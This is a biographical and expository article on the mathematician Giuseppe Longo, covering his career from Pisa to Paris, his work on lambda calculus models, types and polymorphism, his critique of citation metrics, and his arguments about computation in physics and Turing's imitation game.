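# Giuseppe Longo: his career from lambda calculus to the epistemology of physics and biology

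## Training and posts, from Pisa to Paris

Giuseppe Longo (born in Rome in 1947) is an Italian mathematician and epistemologist. He is an emeritus research director of the Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS), France's national research organisation, and works at the École Normale Supérieure (ENS) in Paris. For roughly twenty years he studied the mathematics behind programming languages, mostly in Pisa and with long stays in the United States. During the 1990s, by then in Paris, he turned to epistemology, the study of how people build knowledge and its limits. He was mainly interested in the concepts physicists and biologists use to organise what they study. This work led to a theory of organisms, which he developed with colleagues from both sciences, and to a long criticism of the idea that nature and the mind are forms of computation.

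### Pisa and the theory of computation

Longo took his degree in mathematics, with honours, at the University of Pisa in February 1971. Short biographies round or shift many of his dates, and the fullest record is his own month-by-month list in *Curriculum Vitae* (Longo, 2023). His thesis was on the complexity of computing recursive functions, and the ideas behind it recur in all his later work.

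"Recursive function" is the logicians' older name for a computable function, one whose values a step-by-step procedure can calculate. In 1936 Alan Turing made "step-by-step procedure" exact by describing a simple machine with a tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the table determines what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Turing showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can imitate any other whose description is written on its tape. He also showed that no machine can decide, for every program and every input, whether the calculation will ever stop. Complexity theory is the study of how much time or memory machines need to calculate computable functions.

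Alonzo Church had arrived at the same class of functions in a different way. In his lambda calculus everything is a function, and computing means substituting arguments into functions. The expression λx.x+1 stands for the function that takes x to x+1. To calculate (λx.x+1)3, one puts 3 in place of x and gets 3+1, which is 4. Functions can be arguments too. In (λf.f(f 3))(λx.x+1), "add one" takes the place of f and is applied first to 3 and then to the result, which gives 5. (In the pure calculus the numbers and addition are themselves functions, and the plus sign is an abbreviation.) A function can even take itself as its argument. The expression (λx.xx)(λx.xx) turns into itself at every step, so the calculation never ends.

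Church's thesis is the claim that these formal definitions capture everything a person could calculate by following a fixed rule. Nobody can prove it outright, because "following a fixed rule" is an informal notion. The main evidence is that Gödel, Kleene, Church and Turing started from quite different definitions that all turned out to be equivalent. In an interview with the computer scientist Cristian Calude, published as *Giuseppe Longo* in The Human Face of Computing (2014), Longo called the thesis extremely robust but insisted that it concerns only calculation over integers and other discrete data, meaning separate values that one can read exactly. Much of his later argument about physics starts from that restriction.

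Longo also kept returning to incompleteness. Kurt Gödel proved the result in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser sharpened it five years later to cover any consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a procedure can list. Some statements in the language of such a system can be neither proved nor refuted in it. Gödel coded sentences and proofs as numbers, which let him construct an arithmetical sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". In the Calude interview, Longo was struck that Gödel worked entirely by formal means, without appealing to what is true of numbers. He drew a general lesson from this about the limits of formal knowledge, but added that incomplete does not mean useless and that he had spent most of his life on formal systems.

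After his degree, Longo won a three-year scholarship at Pisa in logic and computability. From October 1971 he took part in the logic seminar run at the Scuola Normale Superiore by Ennio De Giorgi, an analyst famous for solving Hilbert's nineteenth problem, for whom logic was something of a second interest. Longo's first teaching post, from November 1971, was as assistant professor for methods of optimisation for differential equations. He had tenure as an assistant from March 1973, and in 1974 the Unione Matematica Italiana, the Italian mathematical society, gave him its national award for young mathematicians.

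His subjects then moved gradually towards computing. He taught mathematical logic at Genoa in 1975/76 while still an assistant at Pisa, and from November 1976 he held a second appointment at Pisa, as "professore incaricato" of mathematical methods in computer science. He became associate professor of mathematical logic in August 1980 and full professor of computer science in November 1987. Longo recalls in *Giuseppe LONGO, short CV* that he also helped build up Pisa's new graduate programme in theoretical computer science from 1982 to 1989.

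### The stays abroad

Between 1978 and 1988 Longo was often away from Pisa.

| Place | Dates | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Utrecht University | December 1978; September and October 1979 | Visiting scientist, then visiting professor |
| University of Oxford | January and February 1980 | Visiting scholar |
| University of California, Berkeley | March to December 1980 | Research associate |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | January to October 1981 | Research associate |
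| ETH Zurich | October 1982 | Visiting scientist |
| Carnegie Mellon University, Pittsburgh | Academic year 1987/88; June and August 1988 | Invited professor, then summer research |
| Digital Equipment Corporation, Palo Alto | July 1988 | Consultant |

In his short CV, Longo reports spending three years at American universities and six months at Utrecht and Oxford combined. The months listed in his full CV add up to slightly less: about two years and eight months in America, even counting the month at Digital, and five months at Utrecht and Oxford.

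The twenty months at Berkeley and MIT did the most to settle his direction. At Berkeley he worked on the Paris-Harrington theorem, a statement about finite sets that is true but can't be proved from the usual axioms of arithmetic, which makes it a concrete example of incompleteness. Longo writes that the following year at MIT steered him back towards the theory of programming languages. He kept up the connection with MIT, sharing an Italian-American research grant with Kim Bruce and MIT's Albert Meyer from 1982 to 1986. His month in Zurich began a two-year correspondence with the logician Georg Kreisel.

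Longo became associate professor at Pisa while he was in California and full professor while he was in Pittsburgh. He was a full professor for three academic years but spent only the second, 1988/89, at Pisa. By then his closest scientific ties were abroad, with his lambda calculus co-authors Roger Hindley in Britain and Henk Barendregt in the Netherlands, and with the groups at MIT and Carnegie Mellon.

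### Paris

Longo came to ENS in October 1989 as an invited professor for eight months, and taught functional programming languages and a master's course. After a summer as an associate research director, he joined the CNRS in November 1990 as "directeur de recherche", a full-time research post roughly equal in rank to professor. The CNRS placed him in the computer science laboratory at ENS. Between 1991 and 1993 he also consulted for Digital's research laboratory in Paris. He reached the upper grade of his CNRS post in November 1994.

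He stayed at ENS for twenty-one years. During that time his research moved from programming languages to physics and biology, and he set up and led teams there for the new work. He spent his last year before retirement, from October 2011 to July 2012, at the École Polytechnique's centre for applied epistemology (CREA), to which he had given a fifth of his time since 2004. Several short biographies, including the one on his own home page, mistakenly place him at ENS until 2012.

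In July 2012 Longo became emeritus and returned to ENS, this time to the Centre Cavaillès. He says his emeritus term runs until July 2027. His home page still lists him as emeritus and gives an office address at the centre, on the rue d'Ulm.

The Centre Cavaillès is a small group for the history and philosophy of science, named after Jean Cavaillès, a philosopher of mathematics and member of the French Resistance whom the Germans shot in 1944. Since January 2014 it has been part of République des Savoirs, a joint unit of the CNRS, ENS and the Collège de France that brings together scholars of literature, philosophy and science. A committee of AERES, then the French agency for evaluating research, examined the plan for the unit in November 2012, a few months after Longo's arrival. According to AERES's *République des savoirs* (2013), the centre had by then been working for about ten years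 and was headed by Michel Morange, a biologist and historian of biology. Longo, a mathematician who had taken up the theory of organisms, would have found colleagues with related interests there, as the centre's recent conferences had dealt with Jacques Monod, Claude Bernard, the origins of life, and chance, holism and reductionism.

The centre has since moved some way from those subjects. The *Rapport d'évaluation de l'unité République des Savoirs* (2024), by Hcéres, the agency that replaced AERES, gives the centre's theme as social epistemology and its staff as eight. The centre had won all the unit's large project grants, for work on subjects including gender equality in European research, research integrity and the coordination of medical teams in extreme conditions. The evaluators also complained that the unit's teams worked largely apart from one another. Mathias Girel now leads the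 centre, according to the Collège de France's *Republic of Knowledge* page. Longo has used the centre more as a base than as a research programme, and has done much of his work as emeritus with people elsewhere.

From 2013 to 2019 Longo was also an adjunct professor at the School of Medicine of Tufts University in Boston, where he worked with the cancer biologists Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein. In 2014 he was a resident fellow of the Institut d'Études Avancées (IEA) in Nantes, and then an associate until 2017. His project there, "Laws of the Gods, Men and Nature", was about what the word "law" should mean in biology. According to the IEA, it started from the hypothesis that the physicists' notion of a law of nature still carries religious and legal assumptions, which now hinder original thinking about living things. Longo organised two conferences on the question, in October 2015 and February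 2017, and edited a volume from them.

### The journal and the case against counting citations

In 1990, the year he joined the CNRS, Longo founded *Mathematical Structures in Computer Science* at Cambridge University Press. He was its editor-in-chief until 2015 and has remained an editor since. He had been on the board of *Information and Computation* since 1982, and the boards he joined later largely reflect his changing interests: a journal of philosophy of science in 1993, *Biology Forum* in 2011, and *Organisms* in 2016. In 2021 he co-founded the *Annals of Mathematics and Philosophy*. From 2006 he also directed a French book series on the sciences. The Academia Europaea elected him a member in 1992.

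Longo also used the journal to comment on how institutions judge research. In January 2009 it published the *Editors' note* (2009), which Longo wrote and all 34 editors signed, among them Robin Milner, Dana Scott, Gordon Plotkin and Jean-Yves Girard. The note criticizes bibliometrics, the use of citation counts to rank journals, laboratories and people. It opens by imagining citation indexes for the year 1600. Many gifted geometers were then refining epicycles, the circles upon circles that reproduced the motion of the planets around a fixed Earth, and they cited one another. An index would have ranked them highest just as astronomy was abandoning their approach. The editors worry less about unfair rankings than about what young researchers will no longer dare to try if a job depends on the approval of the largest fields.

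Many of the more technical complaints come from a statement by the ENS computer science department. A citation counts towards a journal's impact only if it comes within two years of publication. The indexes cover few books and few conference proceedings, although much of the important work in computer science appears at the big conferences. The rankings also contradict each other. The journal that came first in the ISI index came 195th in CiteSeer, and CiteSeer's first came 26th in ISI. Very successful ideas stop being counted, because people write "Riemann manifolds" without citing Riemann.

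The clash between rankings is solid evidence against using any one of them mechanically, at least in computer science as the databases then stood. The *Editors' note* gives no data for its broader claim that depth and originality do not correlate with how quickly others cite a paper. One of the studies it draws on looked at four researchers. The epicycle story shows that an index could mislead badly at a turning point in a science, but not how often this happens. The editors want jury members to read the work instead and say, at their own risk, that it is profound and original. They do not discuss how juries go wrong, and a jury of epicycle experts in 1600 might have done no better than the index.

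The note reflected a view of how research gets done, which Longo put more personally to Calude. When asked what his moves between countries had given him, he said that very few researchers can do relevant work without interaction, and that he tries to teach his students that ["two interacting brains think and produce much more than the double"](#).

Longo also said that collaboration is hard, especially between disciplines, and that good researchers choose their partners carefully. He accepted that competing for a post or for limited funds is sometimes part of research, but he thought it a disaster to make competition the point of science. He blamed this trend on the example of the financial markets, and noted that the rating agencies had given Enron and Lehman Brothers top marks until just before they collapsed. His example of good collaboration was Mathieu Hoyrup and Cristóbal Rojas, two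 doctoral students he supervised with the mathematician Stefano Galatolo. They defended separate theses in June 2008, and their main result, on two definitions of randomness, spans both.

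## Lambda calculus, types and categories

For most of the 1980s Longo worked on the question of what mathematical object a program stands for, which Dana Scott and Christopher Strachey had raised at Oxford around 1970. Two programs with very different texts can calculate the same thing. If every program stands for some object, one can show that two programs are interchangeable, without running either, by showing that they stand for the same object. Computer scientists call this approach denotational semantics.

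They usually try it out first on the lambda calculus, which is the core of many programming languages. Longo thought the calculus also mattered as the basic theory of functions, just as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is the basic theory of numbers. He made this comparison in *The Lambda-Calculus* (1998), course notes that grew out of a 1986 lecture of his, and objected to treating the calculus as just one more way to define the computable functions.

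### Lambda models

In the lambda calculus, any term can be applied to any other, including itself. If every term stands for a function from a set D to D, each element of D therefore has to serve both as a function and as an argument, and D would have to contain all the functions from D to D. This is impossible if D has at least two elements, because Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that such a set always has more functions to itself than elements (a set of two elements has four).

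Scott solved the problem in 1969 by admitting only continuous functions, meaning those for which any finite piece of the output depends on only a finite piece of the input. This restriction excludes no computable function, since a calculation that gives an answer uses only a finite part of its input.

Once there was one model, logicians wanted to know what should count as a model in general. Longo and the British logician Roger Hindley gave a definition in *Lambda-Calculus Models and Extensionality* (1980). The textbook chapter *Models* (2006) sets it out as follows. A lambda model has a set D, an operation that applies one element of D to another, and a rule that gives each term a value in D once its free variables have values. The rule must meet six conditions:

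1. A variable has whatever value one has assigned to it.
2. The value of MN is the value of M applied to the value of N.
3. Renaming a bound variable, as in going from λx.x to λy.y, changes nothing.
4. If M and N have the same value whichever element of D one assigns to x, then λx.M and λx.N have the same value.
5. The value of a term depends only on its free variables.
6. Applying the value of λx.M to an element d gives the value that M has when x stands for d.

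The fourth condition, weak extensionality, requires terms that are equal for every argument to define equal functions. Without it, a structure can handle application but fail as a model. Combinatory algebras, for example, build their functions from two constants, K and S, instead of using λ. As *Addressing Machines as models of lambda-calculus* (2021) points out, some of them give different values to terms that are equal in the lambda calculus.

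Full extensionality is stronger because it requires any two elements of D that always give the same results to be the same element. A model that Longo studied at MIT shows the difference. He wrote about it first in a laboratory memo, *Power Set Models of Lambda-Calculus* (1981), and then in *Set-Theoretical Models of λ-Calculus* (1983). Gordon Plotkin, Erwin Engeler and Scott devised the construction. It starts from a set A of atoms and adds instructions of the form (β; b), which mean "output b if the input contains everything in the finite set β". Both b and the members of β can be atoms or earlier instructions. The elements of the model are all the sets of atoms and instructions. To apply d to e, one carries out every instruction in d whose condition e meets and collects the outputs. The identity function λx.x is the set of all instructions (β; b) in which b belongs to β. When applied to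 e, it outputs exactly the members of e.

Atoms aren't instructions, so the set A outputs nothing, whatever one applies it to. The empty set also outputs nothing. The two sets are different but behave identically, so full extensionality fails. Weak extensionality holds because the model turns each function into one standard set of instructions.

### Two programs that never give an answer

Logicians write Ω for (λx.xx)(λx.xx), a term whose calculation never ends. When applied to an argument, the function λx.Ω discards it and runs Ω. Whether Ω and λx.Ω should have the same meaning depends on what counts as a result.

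A Böhm tree, named after the Italian computer scientist Corrado Böhm, records what calculating a term eventually produces. The top of the tree contains any leading λs and the first variable after them, called the head variable. The trees of that variable's arguments go below it. If the calculation never produces a head variable, the tree is just the symbol ⊥, for "undefined". Neither Ω nor λx.Ω ever produces one, so both have the tree ⊥.

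In his 1983 paper Longo used trees that also keep the leading λs of such terms. He defined a term's order as the largest number of λs that one can bring to its front. Ω has order 0 and its tree is ⊥, while λx.Ω has order 1 and its tree is λx.⊥. Some terms have infinite order. If Y is a term for which YM = M(YM), and K is λx.λy.x, then YK equals λy.YK, a function that takes one argument after another and never returns a result. Longo gave such terms their own symbol, ⊤. He described the trees as partly known already, and noted that they order terms in the same way as a relation Jean-Jacques Lévy had defined earlier. They are now usually called Lévy–Longo trees.

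Longo also showed that the instruction model can match either kind of tree, depending on how λ is interpreted. Under the standard interpretation, two terms have the same value exactly when they have the same Böhm tree. He then found a second interpretation, with the same set and the same application, that gives the equations of the Lévy–Longo trees. One way to get this effect is to add all the atoms to the value of every term of the form λx.M. Atoms do nothing when applied, so no calculation changes, but λx.Ω now has the value A while Ω still has the empty set. Application therefore doesn't determine the meaning of λ in this model. Longo proved that it does in some other models, such as those of the same kind without atoms.

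The distinction matters in lazy languages such as Haskell, which evaluate a term only as far as needed and don't evaluate inside a function before it receives an argument. In such a language, λx.Ω is already a value. A Haskell program that evaluates λx.Ω and then prints 5 will print 5, whereas one that evaluates Ω first will hang. *A Calculus of Inheritance* (2026) calls the Lévy–Longo tree the standard tree semantics of the lazy lambda calculus. The tree's root is ⊥ exactly when lazy evaluation of the term never stops. *Cyclic Graphs and Memoization in Pure λ-Calculus* (2026) is about evaluating a term into a graph that represents its Lévy–Longo tree and may contain loops. For instance, a single λ that points back to itself can represent the infinite row of λs in YK.

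Lévy–Longo trees do not record how many steps a calculation takes. *Discriminating Lambda-Terms Using Clocked Boehm Trees* (2012) compares two terms that both produce λs forever. One takes a step of calculation for every λ, and the other takes a step for every two. Both have the same Lévy–Longo tree, so telling them apart requires adding step counts to the trees.

### Functions that take functions as inputs

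Turing's definition of computability covers functions from numbers to numbers. But many programs take other programs as inputs, and a function on the whole numbers has infinitely many values, so a program cannot receive all of them at once. Longo and Eugenio Moggi, later known for bringing monads into programming theory, addressed this problem in *The Hereditary Partial Effective Functionals and Recursion Theory in Higher Types* (1984).

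Longo and Moggi arranged numbers and functions in levels. Numbers are at level 0, and the partial computable functions, which may give no answer for some inputs, are at level 1. A level-2 operation turns level-1 functions into level-1 functions, and so on. To define computability at level 2, they considered families of level-1 functions φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, for which a single program calculates φ(x)(y) from x and y. A level-2 operation is computable if it turns every such family into another such family. The same definition works one level up, with level-1 functions replacing the numbers that index the family.

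One operation takes a function f and returns the constant function 1 if f(0) has a value and the constant function 0 if it doesn't. Let φ(n) be a function that has a value at 0 exactly when the nth program halts. The family φ passes the test, since a single program can run the nth program for any given n and return a value if it halts. But applying the operation to the whole family would determine which programs halt, and Turing showed that no machine can do that. So the operation isn't computable.

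Although this definition does not involve continuity, Longo and Moggi proved that at every level it gives exactly the computable continuous functions that Scott and Yuri Ershov had defined topologically. They also proved Longo's 1982 conjecture that each level has a universal family from which one can obtain all the others. Longo remarked in his course notes that the definition is elementary but the proofs seem to need topology. The agreement between two such different definitions is good evidence that they capture a natural notion, much as the agreement between Turing's and Church's definitions supports Church's thesis.

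The work grew out of the draft that began Longo's correspondence with Kreisel in 1982. In the 1950s, Kreisel and Stephen Kleene had each defined the class of higher-level functions that Longo and Moggi's paper also characterizes. In *Selected publications by Giuseppe Longo, after 1990*, a list on his website, Longo credits the correspondence, which includes four letters from Kreisel, with motivating this paper and a second one with Moggi.

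### Types and categories

A type describes what a program accepts and returns. For example, a program of type Int → Bool takes an integer and returns true or false. The simplest typed lambda calculus doesn't allow the self-application xx, because x would need to have both type A and type A → B, and these are never the same. It therefore also excludes Ω, which contains xx. Longo compared type-checking to dimensional analysis in physics. A physicist who finds a length on one side of an equation and a time on the other knows there is a mistake before doing any arithmetic.

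Category theory provides models of such languages. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, which can be joined end to end. Here the objects are types and the arrows are programs. A category is cartesian closed if, roughly, it has an object A × B of pairs and an object A → B of functions for any two objects A and B. Joachim Lambek and Scott showed that the models of the typed lambda calculus with pairs are exactly the cartesian closed categories of a concrete kind. The untyped calculus is a special case that needs an object A containing a copy of A → A, which Cantor's argument rules out for ordinary sets.

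Polymorphism brings back the problem of size. In the polymorphic lambda calculus of Jean-Yves Girard and John Reynolds, a program can take a type as its input. The identity program, which has type ∀X.X→X, takes any type X and returns the identity function on X. "Any type" includes ∀X.X→X itself. Kim Bruce, Albert Meyer and John Mitchell note in *The Semantics of Second-Order Lambda Calculus* that a simple counting argument rules out reading these types as ordinary sets of functions.

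Longo and his co-authors mostly used a solution based on code numbers. A type is a collection of whole numbers, together with a relation that holds between two numbers when they code the same thing. A program from A to B must send codes for the same thing in A to codes for the same thing in B. The type ∀X.X→X is the intersection of the relations for X→X over all types X. This intersection is also a relation between whole numbers, so it is not too large to be a type. Scott called such types "modest sets".

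Longo and Andrea Asperti brought this material together in *Categories, Types and Structures* (1991), a textbook of about 300 pages from MIT Press. It starts from the definition of a category and goes as far as models of the polymorphic calculus. The book is out of print, and Longo offers it free on his website with the publisher's permission.

### When two types are the same

Suppose a programmer wants a function that takes a name and an age and returns true or false. A library might have one that takes the age first and returns a second function, which takes the name and returns true or false. The types differ, but the programmer can convert either function into the other and back without losing anything. Two types A and B are provably isomorphic if there are programs from A to B and from B to A, and one can prove in the calculus that running one after the other, in either order, returns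 the original input.

In *Provable Isomorphisms of Types* (1992), Bruce, Roberto Di Cosmo and Longo determined which types are provably isomorphic in the typed lambda calculus with pairs and a type 1 that has a single element. Two types are provably isomorphic exactly when one can be turned into the other using a set of seven equations. These equations are familiar from school if one reads × as multiplication and A → B as "B to the power A".

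| Equation between types | The same equation for numbers |
|---|---|
| A × B = B × A | ab = ba |
| A × (B × C) = (A × B) × C | a(bc) = (ab)c |
| (A × B) → C = A → (B → C) | c^(ab) = (c^b)^a |
| A → (B × C) = (A → B) × (A → C) | (bc)^a = b^a · c^a |
| A × 1 = A | a · 1 = a |
| A → 1 = 1 | 1^a = 1 |
| 1 → A = A | a^1 = a |

In the library example, the first equation turns (Name × Age) → Bool into (Age × Name) → Bool, and the third turns that into Age → (Name → Bool). A search tool can use the equations to find functions whose types differ from the requested type only in these ways. In 1989, Mikael Rittri had proposed searching program libraries by type.

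The theorem covers only isomorphisms that hold whatever the basic types are. For example, there is a one-to-one correspondence between whole numbers and pairs of whole numbers, but Int = Int × Int doesn't follow from the seven equations because it depends on a fact about numbers.

### The Genericity Theorem

A polymorphic program seems to do the same thing at every type. Longo, Kathleen Milsted and Sergei Soloviev proved a surprisingly strong form of this idea in *The Genericity Theorem and Effective Parametricity in Polymorphic Lambda-Calculus* (1993). If two terms M and N of the same type ∀X.σ are provably equal in the calculus when applied to a single type τ, then M and N are themselves provably equal, and so they agree at every type.

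Suppose one program of type ∀X.X→X→X returns the first of its two inputs and another returns the second. The calculus can't prove them equal at Int. By the theorem, it can't prove them equal at any other type either, because they would then be equal at every type, including Int.

The theorem needs one equation, called Axiom C, that the polymorphic calculus lacks. If M has type ∀X.σ and X doesn't occur in σ, the axiom makes M applied to τ equal to M applied to τ′ for any two types τ and τ′. In other words, a program whose result type doesn't mention X can't give different results for different choices of X.

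Let p be an unknown program of type ∀X.Int, which takes a type and returns an integer. Let M be the program that takes a type and runs p on it, and let N be the program that takes a type, ignores it and runs p on Bool. M and N agree at Bool. Without Axiom C, nothing guarantees that they agree at String, because p might return 3 for Bool and 7 for String.

Axiom C holds in the code-number model, but the Genericity Theorem is about what the calculus can prove, and it does not hold in every model. In a type with only one element, a program that returns its first input and one that returns its second give the same result, although the two programs differ at other types. Adding a one-element type to the calculus, with an axiom that all its elements are equal, would make the theorem fail. Longo later wrote with Thomas Fruchart about how the theorem bears on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's argument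 that one can prove a statement about all properties without checking them one by one.

### Records, inheritance and overloading

Longo and Bruce applied the same methods to object-oriented programming in their work on records, which are bundles of named fields. An employee record with a name and a salary should work wherever a program expects a person record with only a name, so Employee is a subtype of Person. In their paper *A Modest Model of Records, Inheritance, and Bounded Quantification*, one type is a subtype of another when its relation between code numbers is contained in the other's. Every code for an employee is therefore also a code for a person, and two codes for employees with the same name but different salaries represent different employees but the same person.

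Bounded quantification lets a program work for all subtypes of a given type. A function that takes two records with a salary field and returns the one with the higher salary can have the type ∀X≤{salary: Int}. X×X→X. Given two employee records, it returns a whole employee record, including the name.

In this model, a function that gives someone a raise can't have the type ∀X≤{salary: Int}. X→X. X could be a subtype containing only one code number, n, and the function would then have to return n when given n. Since this is true for every n, the only function of that type is the identity, so a language needs other typing rules for updating records.

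Luca Cardelli, then at Digital's research laboratory in Palo Alto, had designed a language called Quest that combined polymorphism, subtyping and records. Quest also has kinds, which classify types as types classify values. One kind contains all the subtypes of a given type. In *A Semantic Basis for Quest* (1991), Cardelli and Longo wrote out the typing rules and gave them a meaning using code numbers. They left recursion, which most real programs use, for later work.

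With Giuseppe Castagna and Giorgio Ghelli, Longo then studied programs that do different things for different types of input. *A Calculus for Overloaded Functions with Subtyping* (1995) treats an overloaded function as a collection of ordinary functions, and the type of the argument determines which one runs. Suppose "describe" has one branch for shapes and another for circles, and a procedure calls it on an input declared only as a shape. If that input is a circle, the circle branch runs. This is because the calculus chooses a branch only after evaluating the argument, which object-oriented programmers call late binding.

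Overloading is safe under two conditions. Each argument must have a single best branch, and if one branch accepts a subtype of what another accepts, its result type must be a subtype of the other's result type. Without the second condition, a procedure that needs a number from "describe" could get text when "describe" is applied to a circle. Overloading is designed to break the principle behind Axiom C, and Longo compared the two kinds of polymorphism in a paper of the same year.

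### Later use, and the people involved

Longo argues for the lasting value of this work in his list of publications. Under the heading "Some of the Good Old Papers that resist", he lists five papers, one written alone, one with Hindley and three with Moggi, with works from 2008 to 2025 that cite them. He dedicates the section to the journal impact factor and to a referee who told him not to cite papers more than two or three years old. He chose these examples himself, and one or two citations per paper show that people still read the papers, but not how much they matter.

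Other people's papers give stronger evidence of the early work's influence. *On Models of the Planar Lambda Calculus* (2026) studies a calculus that restricts how terms may use their variables. It needs a stronger form of weak extensionality in general, but it describes the usual form as the one typically found in definitions of a lambda model and proves that the two forms coincide for ordinary sets and functions. The trees are used more widely. *Trees from Functions as Processes* (2018) uses them to study translations of the lambda calculus into a language of communicating processes, and *Approximation theory for distant Bang calculus* (2026) relates its own trees to them. Lévy deserves part of the credit for the trees, as Longo acknowledged from the start.

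Longo makes no similar case in his list for the papers on Quest, records and overloading. Quest remained a research language, and it is hard to say how much the designers of widely used languages took from its semantics.

Much of Longo's influence probably came through his students and collaborators. By 2014 he had supervised 33 master's theses and 19 doctoral theses, according to The Human Face of Computing. His doctoral students included Asperti, who went on to lead the development of the proof assistant Matita; Di Cosmo, who founded Software Heritage, an archive of the world's source code; and Castagna, who continued to work on type systems at the CNRS. Longo also shared a grant with Mitchell and the logician Solomon Feferman at Stanford from 1989 to 1992, and ran the Paris group of a European project on types, led by Girard, from 1993 to 1998. He was still taking part in Soloviev's project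 on invertible programs in 2005, when most of his own research was about physics and biology.

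## Physics and biology: where computation stops being a good description

Longo moved gradually from programming languages to physics and biology between 1993 and 2002. The logicians of the 1930s had defined computation as one machine working through one list of steps, and the result did not depend on where or when each step took place. By the 1990s, many programs ran at the same time on computers in different places, without a common clock. If two people draw money from the same account at different cash machines, for example, the result can depend on which request arrives first. In his CV, Longo describes a "crisis" between mathematical logic and computer science. The new problems were mainly about space and time, which the older theory had left out, so he went back to ask how people come to understand space and time.

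From 1993 to 1999 he coordinated an interdisciplinary group on cognition at ENS, which he had started with the physicist Jean-Pierre Nadal and the psychologist Dominique Lestel. He then led Geometry and Cognition (2000–2002), a project with 14 participants from mathematics, physics, biology and philosophy. One of its subjects was the geometry of the primary visual cortex, where the brain begins to organise signals from the eyes into shapes. In October 2002 he set up a team at ENS called Complexity and Morphological Information. The team wanted a theory of information that accounted for shape, rather than the usual one based on strings of 0s and 1s, because what a protein does depends on how it folds in three dimensions.

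The two physicists who helped Longo most were Francis Bailly and Thierry Paul. Bailly wrote a book and the first papers on organisms with him, and Longo says in The Human Face of Computing that he learned much of what he knew about the natural sciences from Bailly. Paul, who works on quantum mechanics, taught a course with Longo at ENS, taking turns with him to give two-hour lectures.

### Measurement, chaos and repetition

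Longo (2012), in *Incomputability in Physics and Biology*, sets out the argument about physics that grew out of this work. It has five steps:

1. People have access to a physical process only through measurement, and in classical physics a measurement gives an interval, never an exact number.
2. In a chaotic system, differences too small to measure grow until they are large enough to see.
3. Someone who starts such a system twice from the same measured state will therefore see two different results.
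4. A function always gives the same output for the same input, so the process doesn't define a function from measured inputs to measured outputs.
5. A computer reads its data exactly, and if it restarts from the same digits it repeats its run exactly.

Longo's usual example is a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. A tiny change in temperature is enough to send it along a different path.

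One can calculate how fast such differences grow for the formula x → 4x(1−x), which Longo uses as an example in *Laplace, Turing et la géométrie impossible du "jeu de l'imitation"* (2002). Each value of x between 0 and 1 gives the next. Starting from 0.3, one gets 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994, then about 0.022. Writing x as sin²θ turns 4x(1−x) into 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle and any error in it, and the error in x also doubles on average.

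Suppose a measurement gives x to within 10⁻¹⁰. After n steps the error is about 2ⁿ × 10⁻¹⁰. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, the error reaches about 0.86 after 33 steps, and the measurement is then useless for predicting x. An instrument ten times as accurate would add only three or four steps. A computer's rounding errors grow in the same way, but they are the same every time, so if it restarts from the same digits, it will produce the same sequence however long it runs.

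Longo argues that a physical process that defines no function doesn't compute an uncomputable one. He therefore calls it a mistake to conclude, as some people do, that if physics isn't fully computable, nature must be computing functions that no Turing machine can. For processes stable enough to define a function, he thinks the question of computability becomes trivial. If the accessible world is finite, one could divide it into small cubes, list which cube leads to which, and call the list a program.

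The argument is weaker against the view that nature has exact states that nobody can measure. In classical mechanics the exact state determines the future, so there is a function from exact states to later ones. Longo accepts this, and says that a God who measured exactly would know the outcome. *Réponse : continu vs. discret mathématiques et régimes de causalité* (Longo, 2002) places unpredictability at the interface between people and the world. His argument therefore limits what people can know and predict, but can't rule out that nature is a computation underneath. It also doesn't exclude functions that return probabilities instead of single results, many of which are computable.

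Longo also makes a separate argument about dimension. A computer can code two whole numbers a and b as the single number 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ and recover both, so it can store a plane of separate points on a one-dimensional tape. But no continuous and reversible map turns a plane into a line, and the number of dimensions matters in physics. Heat, for instance, spreads differently along a wire than through a block. A programmer can write a simulation that keeps track of which points are neighbours in three dimensions, but the dimension is then in the program, not in the way the computer stores the data. Church's thesis also loses its main support when one moves from whole numbers to real numbers, because the various definitions of computability no longer agree. Longo adds that none of these systems has a universal machine in Turing's sense. This seems too strong, since Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen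 Smale described a universal machine for their system in 1989.

### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He considered the objection that the nervous system is continuous, and agreed that it isn't a discrete-state machine, because a small error in information about the size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference later. But he thought this wouldn't help the interrogator, who sees only text. His example was a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer asked for π could imitate the analyser's slightly inaccurate answers by choosing at random among values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15.

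Longo replaces the person in Turing's imitation game with a physical system and has the observer restart both it and the computer from the same conditions. The computer then retraces its path exactly, but a double pendulum doesn't, and after a while the difference shows even in rounded measurements.

Turing's random numbers would stop the computer from repeating itself. Longo concedes that an observer then couldn't tell the computer from dice or a lottery. He suggests playing instead against turbulent water, in which whirlpools keep their shape for a long time amid the disorder. Random changes during a simulation can break up a whirlpool in a way that real water would not. Longo bases this claim on experience with numerical methods and reports no trial with observers. The programmer could also do better by changing only the starting values, by less than the measurement error, and then following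 the equations as before. Weather forecasters do much the same by running a forecast many times from slightly different starting points.

Longo also found a mistake in Turing's paper. Turing wrote that reasonably accurate knowledge of a discrete machine's state gives reasonably accurate knowledge of its later states. A computer running x → 4x(1−x) is a counterexample, since one can predict its later values only by knowing its data exactly. Someone who knows the first value only approximately will soon be wrong about the rest.

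Longo says little about the people in Turing's game. In a footnote he suggests asking a person and a machine a thousand questions, then repeating them the next day. The person's answers would change but keep their sense. He dismisses random variation by the machine as closer to a swindle than a counter-strategy, although language models now vary their wording at random and usually keep the sense. The game was about imitation, and Longo accepts that imitating something is different from modelling it. A model is meant to capture what produces the behaviour, as in Turing's own 1952 paper on chemical patterns in embryos.

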